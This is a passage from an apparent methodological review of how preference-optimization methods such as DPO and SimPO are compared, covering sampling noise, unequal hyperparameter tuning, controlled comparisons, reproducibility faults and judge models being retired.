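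This rule selects each token with probability exactly $p_i$. Normally each model gets its own $u$ values, but in coupled generation both models use the same values. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The models choose the same token 43% of the time with separate random numbers and 89% of the time with shared ones. Sharing the numbers changes how often the models' choices match without changing either model's own probabilities.

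Coupling produces more ties than separate sampling. If one model gives the better of two possible answers 50% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, separate sampling gives the first model 30% wins, 20% losses and 50% ties. Coupling gives it 10% wins, no losses and 90% ties.

With three or more models, this can change a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. The three models give the better answer to the first prompt 40%, 48% and 50% of the time, and to the second 100%, 90% and 89% of the time. The last column here recalculates their example with ties as half a win:

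| | Win rate, separate | Win rate, coupled | Ties as half a win, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 15.5% | 5.3% | 50.4% |
| Model 2 | 15.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| Model 3 | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with separate random numbers and first with shared ones, but this reversal depends on counting ties as no win. When ties count as half a win, both kinds of sampling give the same scores and rank model 1 first. The scores will match in this way whenever a prompt has only two possible answers, but they may not for free text, where answers can vary in quality by many degrees.

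The researchers also tested six Llama models on 500 chat prompts with ten random seeds, again counting only outright wins. With separate random numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it were statistically tied for first, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model was alone in first place. Sharing random numbers therefore broke the tie but did not change the order of the six averages.

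For papers on preference optimization, the main benefit of coupling is probably lower noise. On tests with right and wrong answers, coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples to estimate the difference between similar models. Coupling helps most under these conditions, and models trained from the same starting model often meet them because they share a vocabulary and often have similar probabilities. If each model is compared with stored answers from a fixed opponent, coupling doesn't change either model's expected win rate, but it can make the estimated difference between them more precise. Coupling has no effect under greedy decoding.

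### One setting, the best setting or a full curve

For nine methods and AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, three policies would need these numbers of judgments per starting model:

| Policy | Judgments |
|---|---|
| One setting for all methods | 7,245 |
| Best of five temperatures per method, chosen on 200 separate prompts | 16,245 |
| Full curve over five temperatures | 36,225 |

Using one shared setting takes little compute and makes sense when the models will run at that setting in practice, but it can favour whichever method suits the chosen temperature. The SimPO paper limits this risk by choosing the temperature with an older method, so that it isn't tuned to the new one.

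Choosing the best temperature for each method is fairer when the claim is that one training method is better than another. The prompts used to choose the temperature need to be separate from those used for the final comparison, because the highest of five scores partly reflects luck, just as the top score in a table of many methods does. That bias roughly cancels if every method gets the same search, but it favors the new method if only that method gets one. Two hundred prompts are too few to distinguish temperatures whose scores differ by a point, but choosing the wrong one of those makes little difference.

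A full curve of win rate against temperature shows a method's best score and how quickly its performance drops at other temperatures. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) plots this curve for the best version of each method on the Reddit task and shows that lower temperatures work better. Each point needs an error bar, or readers may mistake noise like that in the ODPO results for a real effect. Researchers with a limited budget could draw curves for only the new method and its strongest competitor, which takes 8,050 judgments at five temperatures. If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the paper should report the temperatures at which each one leads.

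## Unequal tuning and what controlled comparisons found

Trying another temperature only requires generating new answers, but trying another learning rate or value of DPO's $\beta$ requires a new training run, and researchers have little reason to spend many runs on older methods. Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers try many hyperparameter settings for a new method and compare its best result with a baseline at fixed default settings.

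### How a search creates a lead

Suppose two equally good methods each have a win rate that averages 40% across the settings a researcher might try, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of $k$ settings has an expected win rate of $40 + 3c_k$, where $c_k$ is the same factor as for the best of $k$ equal methods.

| Settings tried | Expected best win rate |
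|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 43.5% |
| 12 | 44.9% |
| 24 | 45.8% |

A paper that tried 24 settings for its own method and one for DPO would report a lead of 5.8 points on average. That is larger than SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO with three of its four starting models. Real searches usually produce smaller leads, because neighbouring settings tend to get similar scores and a published default is usually better than a random choice.

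A well-tuned model writes better answers than a poorly tuned one and will probably win again on a larger set of prompts. Adding prompts therefore wouldn't reveal that the gain came from the hyperparameter search rather than the loss function.

Trying the same number of settings for each method helps but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. SimPO has two constants of its own, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, while DPO has only $\beta$, so the same number of settings covers DPO's options more densely. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations for SimPO, five values of $\beta$ for DPO and six for LN-DPO, their length-normalized version of DPO. They combined each of these with the same learning rates and one or three passes over the data.

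### DPO and SimPO away from their best settings

The best models from these three searches had almost the same average reward model score. DPO's averaged 1.6, and all three were within 0.05 points of one another. SimPO's had a somewhat higher win rate over the SFT model, about 63.7% compared with DPO's 60.7%, and its answers were 23% shorter.

The differences grew when Ahrabian and colleagues compared each method's 75th-percentile model instead of its best one. DPO's win rate over SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. The researchers recommend starting with SimPO partly because it is less sensitive to its settings, which matters to anyone who can do only a few training runs.

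However, a percentile depends on which settings the researchers put in the grid. DPO's values of $\beta$ ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50. SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5, and its values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.6. SimPO benefited because these narrow ranges drew on a search that Meng and colleagues had already done. Lower values of $\beta$ worked better for DPO, so a grid that stopped at 0.1 would probably have contained fewer failed runs. Ahrabian and colleagues sensibly widened each range until performance levelled off or became very unstable, but this still left DPO with a much wider grid.

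### How much DPO's own settings matter

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, studied DPO alone. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ at each size. One of their measures was an Elo rating, which turns a rating difference $\Delta$ into a probability of winning:

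$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was about 295 points above the worst, which means it would win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which means a 73.3% chance of winning. With the worst settings, the DPO model scored below the SFT model.

SimPO's length-controlled leads over DPO in the four original experiments convert to about 31 to 75 points on this scale. The gap between a good and a bad DPO setting can therefore be four to nine times as large as the gap between SimPO and DPO. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and judges differ, and because the best and worst of 18 settings are extremes. It still suggests that a moderately poor DPO setting could account for a lead as large as SimPO's.

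Researchers often copy a baseline's settings from an earlier paper, but those settings can perform badly on a different dataset. Mahadik and colleagues took the best setting on one preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, and measured how it ranked among nine shared settings on UltraFeedback. In the first row of this table, 0 means the copied setting was the best of the nine and 1 means it was the worst. The second row gives the rank correlation between the settings' scores after about 30% of training on Dolci and their final scores.

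| Model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from copying the setting | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early and final scores, rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

For the two largest models, the best setting for one dataset was the worst for the other. Copying settings between model sizes was also unreliable. On chat benchmarks, the nine settings ranked in a similar order across the two smallest models, and in a similar order across the three largest, but the correlations between the two groups' rankings were all negative.

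Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss (the DPO loss on pairs held back from training) did no better. It averaged 0.62 for chat benchmarks on the same 0-to-1 scale. Validation loss is a particularly poor guide when $\beta$ varies, because $\beta$ is part of its formula.

The second row of the table is more encouraging because early scores can rule out many settings, so researchers could tune a baseline without finishing every run. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led after 30% of training also finished first on the combined benchmarks.

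The study trained only once per setting, so some of the spread is random variation. The best overall value of $\beta$ on Dolci was 0.01 at every size, the lowest value in the grid, so a lower one might have worked better.

### Better labels raise the baseline too

Training data can change a baseline's score as much as its settings can. When Meng and colleagues switched from PairRM's labels to ArmoRM's in the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, which is higher than the 44.7% that SimPO had scored with PairRM's labels.

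SimPO also improved and stayed ahead of DPO on this measure. Meng and colleagues rightly compared the methods on the same labels. If a later paper trained a new method on the better labels but copied DPO's 40.3% from the older table, it would credit its loss function with a gain that DPO also gets from those labels.

### Three controlled comparisons

A controlled comparison is meant to remove such advantages by giving every method the same code, data and starting model. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight loss functions and searched for good settings for each. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered a broader range of methods, including several from classical reinforcement learning, in more than 3,500 training runs. A third comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms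 Actually Differ?*, used a shared code framework, OXRL, and fixed settings for every method.

| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues | *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 | 18 in the results | 8 across model sizes, 20 at 1.5B |
| Models | Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | Gemma 2B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |
| Settings per method | 7 to 36 with Llama 8B | up to 27 per task | 1 |
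| Main measure | AI-judged win rates, mathematics | AI-judged win rates | mathematics |
| Computing time | 651 GPU-days | over 30,000 TPU-hours | about 235 GPU-hours |

### What remained after a search for every method

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimization in one stage and had no $\beta$. The researchers gave both a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$ so that all eight methods followed the same procedure.

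These changes had large effects. With Llama 3.1 8B, one-stage ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding a separate SFT stage raised ORPO to 24.1%. Tuning $\beta$ then added 7.0 points to ORPO's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts and 43.4 points to ASFT's. A comparison that used the original recipes would have made ORPO and ASFT look much worse than they are.

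After tuning, seven of the eight methods won 90.2% to 92.6% of the summary comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. With 500 prompts, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the top seven are practically tied. The task may also have been too easy to show differences between them.

On Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B, differences remained:

| Pairwise method | Win rate | Pointwise method | Win rate |
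|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Suppose the scores are $s_w = 3$ and $s_l = 1$, so the order is already correct. With $\beta = 1$, the two kinds of loss are

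$$-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) = 0.13, \qquad -\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l) = 1.36$$

The pointwise loss is still high because the rejected answer has a positive score. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training wastes some of a model's capacity by shifting scores on pairs the model already ranks correctly. They expect this to matter least when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. Their results fit this prediction, but it is hard to test because they judged difficulty partly after seeing where the gaps appeared.

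The pairwise methods averaged 4.9 points more than the pointwise ones on Arena-Hard. With Llama 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on every measure. This gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/70 or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B, and on the average of six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5 14B. The two groups did not clearly differ with Llama 3B or Qwen2.5 7B.

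Some pairwise methods also differed from each other. With Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. IPO scored slightly higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (24.5% to 23.1%), so SimPO's advantage on Arena-Hard may come partly from longer answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. This fits many of their results but understates differences like the one between SimPO and IPO.

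The search was large but uneven. With Llama 8B, the researchers tried seven settings for SimPO (seven values of $\beta$ at a single learning rate), 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA, so NCA's low score is not due to a small search. But the best learning rate was often at the edge of the grid, including for DPO with both Llama 8B and Mistral, so some methods might have improved further with a wider grid. The researchers also seem to have chosen settings using the same benchmarks they reported, which favours methods with more settings.

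### Was SimPO's DPO baseline well tuned?

In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues stress that tuning is crucial for every method, including DPO. For DPO, they tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best value was 0.003 with Llama 8B and 0.005 with Mistral, both below that range. They used training data similar to that in SimPO's Base experiments, with UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference optimization.

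| Arena-Hard | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Base | 15.9% | 23.4% | 7.5 points |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 21.5% | 2.5 points |

This is probably the best evidence that a limited search for DPO contributed to SimPO's lead, but it isn't proof. The starting models differ, and SimPO scored lower in the second experiment, where it was tested with only one learning rate. The best $\beta$ for DPO also varied with the task. It was 0.05 for Reddit summaries and 0.1 for mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B, and Meng and colleagues' range would have covered both values.

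### A large sweep with an inaccurate judge

Spangher and colleagues gave each method a similar tuning budget. For each task, they tried three learning rates, three weights for a penalty on moving away from the SFT model, and up to three values of a method-specific setting. They chose these values after talking with the methods' developers. A reward model or a rule-based score guided training on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless replies.

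For the final win rates, a Gemma 7B model compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the results:

| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The sample size is better suited to comparing a method with the SFT model than to comparing methods with each other. Two hundred verdicts are enough to detect a 60% to 40% split about 80% of the time. But GRPO's lead of 6 points over DPO on summaries is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are independent.

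Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If it misjudges true wins and true losses equally often, it shrinks the gaps between methods by 60%. Under the same assumption, no method can have an expected win rate above 70%, even if it truly wins every comparison. GRPO's 75% is 1.5 standard errors above this limit, so either the excess was due to chance or the judge's accuracy varied between methods. If the accuracy varied, the ranking could be wrong as well as the size of the gaps.

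The abstract lists IPO among the "consistently top-performing" methods, but IPO ranked only 13th of 18 on helpful and harmless replies. The study tested an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training. It did well on both tasks, but its results don't apply directly to ordinary DPO. The study didn't include SimPO or ORPO.

The paper also has reporting faults. It lists the searched learning rates as 0.0000001, 0.000001 and 0.00001, yet its table of best settings gives 0.0000005 in nine places, for seven methods. Either some methods had a wider search than the paper describes, or the table is wrong. This matters because equal tuning is the study's main strength. The text also cites the win rates as "Table ??", a minor fault because the results are in the appendix.

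Readers should be careful about reusing the best settings. For example, the table lists a $\beta$ of 0 for DPO on summaries. With that value, the standard DPO loss would be $\log 2$ for every pair and the model would learn nothing, so the symbol must mean something else here.

### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* measured accuracy on GSM8K, so its results provide little direct evidence about win rates. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. This table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The SFT row gives results after further training on correct solutions. In the last column, a correct number counts even when the answer is in the wrong format.

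| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO was the worst of these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The larger model was trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because it made little difference to the three methods tested with and without it at 3 billion parameters.

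The reversal is less certain than it looks. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is 2.0 points, about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent, and a seed-handling bug made repeated runs at this size identical. SimPO also leads only when answers must follow the required format. When any format is accepted, it falls to fourth place, 4.0 points behind DPO.

The effect of format is even larger at 3 billion parameters. The starting model solved 10.7% of problems under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT raised the strict score to about 18% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, so the same training looks helpful or harmful depending on which rule is used.

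The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by 0.5 points on MATH. MATH has 5,000 problems, so a score on it has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the results there show no difference among the methods.

### SimPO at a setting its developers don't recommend

SimPO's significant 11.5-point deficit against DPO at 1.5 billion parameters needs particular caution. According to the paper, each variant used its published default settings. But the appendix lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5.

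This changes what the loss asks of the model. SimPO tries to make the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities at least $\gamma/\beta$.

| | $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2.0$, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target gap, $\gamma/\beta$ | 5 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of average token probabilities | 148 to 1 | 1.28 to 1 |
| Weight on a pair with no gap | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Weight on a pair with a gap of 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

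The average here is a geometric mean, and the weight is the factor $\sigma(\gamma - \beta \times \text{gap})$ that scales each update. At the recommended $\beta$, training mostly stops adjusting a pair once the preferred answer is clearly more probable. At 0.1, the updates stay almost as large after that point, pushing towards a gap that few pairs could ever reach. The result is good evidence against using SimPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 on a small model, but not against SimPO as its developers describe it.

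The low $\beta$ may not be the whole explanation, since the same setting produced the top strict score at 7 billion parameters. Without a search over $\beta$ at both sizes, we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from model size and how much from a setting that suits the larger model better.

### Variation between training runs

The same study also shows how much results can vary between runs. Across five runs at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If this figure is typical, two DPO runs that differ only in their seeds will be at least 4 points apart about a fifth of the time. At 3 billion parameters, the two available DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. β-DPO and AlphaPO were less stable, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 5.1 points, while ORPO's was only 0.6.

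None of the 19 variants significantly beat DPO, but the test could have missed sizeable improvements. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* claims an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. With five runs per method, a standard deviation of 2 points and the Bonferroni threshold, an effect would have to be about 7 points to have that chance of being detected, or about 4 points without the correction.

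ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO has an ordinary 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The Bonferroni correction widens the interval to roughly −2 to 10, so the data are compatible with both no improvement and a very large one. Missing the corrected threshold therefore doesn't show that ORPO and DPO perform equally. Narrowing the ordinary interval to ±1 point would take about 40 runs per method if both had DPO's standard deviation.

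### Does the loss function matter?

These studies can be read as showing that the loss function matters little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* takes this view and puts the effect of the loss at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. Fourteen of its 19 variants scored within 3 points of DPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, the tuned pairwise methods scored within 2.5 points of one another on Arena-Hard with Llama 8B. Ahrabian and colleagues found almost no difference in average score between DPO and SimPO at their best.

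The estimate of 1 point is too low even for the study that proposes it, because its 20 variants ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%. Much of that range may come from poor settings, but the study can't separate the effect of a loss from the effect of its settings because it didn't tune any method. The small differences on MATH are also inconclusive, because the models were trained only on GSM8K problems.

Alternatively, the loss may matter under conditions that these studies didn't cover or couldn't measure precisely. The clearest difference that remained after tuning was between pairwise and pointwise losses, and it appeared only with some models. SimPO's best-known results came from chat models trained on pairs of their own answers. None of these studies repeated that experiment with a thorough hyperparameter search for both DPO and SimPO, and none used human judges.

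The first reading fits best for methods that add a small term to DPO. Their claimed gains are often a few points, and a better $\beta$, better labels or a lucky run can produce gains that large. The second reading is more plausible for larger changes, such as dropping the reference model or scoring answers separately. SimPO may still have a real advantage over DPO, but it is probably smaller than originally reported.

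## Why published results are hard to reproduce

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Base. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a lead of 2.5 points in a similar experiment. Unequal tuning probably accounts for part of the difference between these results, but a different tokenizer or starting model could also contribute. Researchers can look for the cause by re-scoring the original answers, generating new answers from the original model, or training the model again.

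| Task | What it needs | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | both models' answers, the judge and its instructions, the scoring code | copying errors, scoring errors, a changed judge |
| Regenerating | the trained model, tokenizer, prompt format and decoding settings, plus everything for scoring | badly formatted prompts, undisclosed settings, lucky samples |
| Retraining | the starting model, preference pairs, training code and all hyperparameters, plus everything for regenerating and scoring | undisclosed training choices, lucky runs, faults in the training code |

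Re-scoring the original answers takes the least work and should come closest to the published number. Generating new answers adds variation. In Song and colleagues' 16 sampled runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 points, so two such scores should be within about 2.4 points of each other 95% of the time. Retraining the model adds the variation between training runs. If re-scoring the original answers gives a different result, the cause must be the judge, the scoring or the published table, whereas a retrained model's score could also differ because of the training or the new answers.

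### Scores that disagree within one paper

Meng and colleagues repeat their main results in a detailed appendix, so readers can check one table against the other. Most scores match, but several for the older methods don't. These older methods include RRHF and SLiC-HF, which train with ranking losses.

| Experiment and score | Method | Main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | RRHF | 5.8% | 6.9% |
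| | CPO | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| | R-DPO | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3-Base, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | RRHF | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| | SLiC-HF | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| | CPO | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard | RRHF | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| | SLiC-HF | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| | CPO | 5.8% | 11.6% |

For Mistral-Base, the scores of RRHF and CPO are swapped between the two tables. For Llama-3-Base, both tables list the same three AlpacaEval scores but next to different methods, and the raw win rates have moved with them. The Arena-Hard scores for Llama-3-Base don't match in any order, so a simple mix-up of rows can't explain the differences.

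The appendix is probably right about the AlpacaEval rows. The model with a length-controlled win rate of 12.3% has a higher raw win rate, 13.7%, which suggests long answers, and its answers average 2,495 characters. This fits CPO, which also wrote unusually long answers with Mistral-Instruct. For R-DPO, the scores published with the released models match the appendix's 9.9%.

None of these differences changes SimPO's lead over the best older method. They matter more for CPO, which ranks last of the nine methods on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Base in the main table but sixth in the appendix. Copying can spread such errors to later papers. The four SimPO scores in Jin and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparison match the original main table exactly, so they probably came from there.

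### One model, several scores

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu. Meng and colleagues measured 26.0% for the same model. Sampling alone would not usually produce a 3.1-point difference, so the decoding settings or the software probably differed too. The difference is almost as large as SimPO's 3.6-point lead over R-DPO when both methods start from this model.

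Both sources give the same scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, 17.1% length-controlled and 14.7% raw, so Meng and colleagues probably reused the leaderboard's answers or scores for this model. If so, the starting model was decoded with different settings from the trained models, which could slightly distort the measured benefit of training but would not affect the comparison among the trained models.

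Small differences in how software formats a prompt can also change a model's answers. A chat template adds markers to the user's message to show where the text and each turn begin, and the tokenizer then converts the result into tokens. The SimPO team's released Llama 3 models use the first version of the Llama 3 tokenizer. With a later version and vLLM, a program for running language models, the prompt sometimes begins with two start-of-text tokens instead of one. This can happen when the template and the tokenizer both add the marker.

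The SimPO team advises users to check that each prompt has only one start token, and to use the older tokenizer with the team's evaluation templates. An extra start token is easy to miss because the program still runs and the answers may look normal. A researcher who misses it could run a new model on correctly formatted prompts and SimPO's model on faulty ones, then credit the difference in results to the training method.

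### One method name, several training recipes

Retraining involves many choices besides the loss function. One is the optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the model's weights. KTO's developers used RMSProp, which scales each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Meng and colleagues trained every method with Adam, which also averages the recent gradients themselves.

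Using one optimizer for every method makes the effect of the loss easier to isolate, but the KTO results then don't reproduce the original KTO recipe. If KTO scores poorly, the loss may be weak or Adam may suit it less well. Meng and colleagues disclosed the change. They also took advice from one of KTO's developers, and one of CPO's developers helped verify the CPO runs, which makes a serious implementation error less likely.

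They write that they started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods, but the released model for ORPO's Mistral-Base row, mistral-orpo-beta, comes from ORPO's own developers. ORPO also scores 63.2 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the SFT model scores 60.1 and no other trained method exceeds 60.9. That row therefore probably describes a model with a different training history.

SimPO's settings are easy to get wrong. In the main text, Meng and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, but the best settings in their appendix are 1.6 for Mistral-Base and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct. Someone who searched only the recommended range would miss both. For version 0.2 of the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, they used a $\beta$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 3, far from the 2.5 and 1.4 in the original version. If a later paper mentions only "SimPO's published settings", readers can't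 tell which pair was used.

Running the same configuration on a different number of GPUs can also change the training recipe, because the batch size is the number of GPUs multiplied by the number of examples each GPU processes before the weights change. Meng and colleagues trained on eight GPUs with a batch size of 128, or 16 examples per GPU. On four GPUs, the same configuration would give a batch size of 64 unless the researcher doubled the number of examples per GPU.

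### Different seeds, identical runs

Changing the seed should change the random choices in a training run. When training starts from an existing model, the main random choice is often the order of the training examples. The code behind *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* used PyTorch's DistributedSampler to set that order and never changed its default seed of 0. The data order was therefore the same in every run, and because the calculations were deterministic, different seeds produced the same trained model.

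The scores showed the fault clearly. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO solved exactly 51.18% of GSM8K's mathematics problems with seeds 42, 123 and 456. The paper says only that the discovery came after the original runs. Its author then passed the seed to the sampler and retrained five methods with the same three seeds:

| Method | Original score | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
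| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 |

The average ranking stayed the same, which supports the paper's main conclusions at this size. But DPO and SimPO scored lower in all three new runs than they did originally, and KTO beat IPO with one seed.

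Identical runs also make statistical tests meaningless. Before the fix, IPO led KTO by 0.68 points with no apparent variation between runs, so a t-test would have made the lead look certain. After the fix, IPO's average lead is 1.09 points, but the standard error is about 1.3, so this larger lead is much weaker evidence than the earlier one appeared to be.

The author also retrained some models at 3 billion parameters, with one or two seeds per method, but none at 0.5 or 7 billion. The main table still lists several scores at those two sizes with "±0.0", which a reader could mistake for stability. The original ten runs at 7 billion parameters took 58 GPU-hours, so repeating them would have cost about $175 at the paper's estimate of $3 per GPU-hour.

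The variation reported at the other model sizes also needs careful interpretation. The paper gives a standard deviation of 2.01 for two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters, which scored 16.45 and 12.43. That calculation divides by the number of runs, while the usual sample estimate divides by one less and gives 2.84. Both figures are very uncertain with only two runs.

In the larger test of 20 DPO variants with five seeds each, 12 variants had the same final training loss across all five seeds, which the paper attributes to the same sampler. Yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds. Identical models should give nearly identical answers under greedy decoding, which this study used. Some of the variation may therefore have come from the evaluation, in which case the significance tests measured something other than differences between training runs.

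The paper suggests that the fault probably affects other studies. It would affect only those whose code also fails to pass on the seed, which researchers can easily check by comparing the order of the first few training examples under two seeds.

### Judges that change or disappear

Researchers often can no longer re-score old answers with the original judge. The next table gives the shutdown dates of some OpenAI models that benchmarks have relied on.

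| Model | Use | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | opponent on Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2, judge on Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| o3-mini | opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0's hard prompts | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge on Arena-Hard v2.0 | 14 January 2027 |

The shutdown dates given for gpt-4-1106-preview conflict. The OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* reprints a later email to developers that lists the model for shutdown on 23 October 2026. A user replied that the model had already disappeared from the API in March, and later said the October date applied only to versions that customers had fine-tuned. Both dates have passed, so as of December 2026 neither GPT-4 version is available through OpenAI's standard API.

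Replacement judges can be short-lived too. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 in place of the two GPT-4 models. It has since scheduled GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, both less than ten months after the shutdowns of the models they were to replace. According to Klu, AlpacaEval added a GPT-4.1 option in August 2025, so this judge will have been usable for about 17 months. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown, but that preview models may disappear with about two weeks' notice.

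Sometimes a service replaces the model used as a judge without interrupting the user's program. Microsoft planned to start upgrading its customers' copies of gpt-4-1106-preview to GPT-4o in March 2025. On the automation platform Make, requests for the retired GPT-4 versions now go to GPT-4.1, although the menu may still display the old name (*OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*). A researcher using such a service could report the wrong judge without knowing it.

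The MT-Bench results from Meng and colleagues show how much a different judge can matter, because they used both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to mark the same 40 models. GPT-4 gave every model a higher mark, by 0.9 to 1.7 points out of 10. Even the smallest increase is larger than the widest gap between any two trained methods in the same experiment under the same judge. The leading methods changed as well:

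| Starting model | Highest mark from GPT-4 Turbo | Highest mark from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | SimPO, 6.0 | SLiC-HF and R-DPO, 7.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO, 6.6 | SLiC-HF and IPO, 7.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | SimPO and R-DPO, 6.6 | KTO, 7.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | five methods, including SimPO, 7.0 | IPO, 8.3 |

Many of these leads are only 0.1 points, so the table is weak evidence that the judges prefer different methods, but strong evidence against mixing their scores. Subtracting a constant from one judge's scores wouldn't make them comparable, because the increase differs between models by up to 0.8 points.

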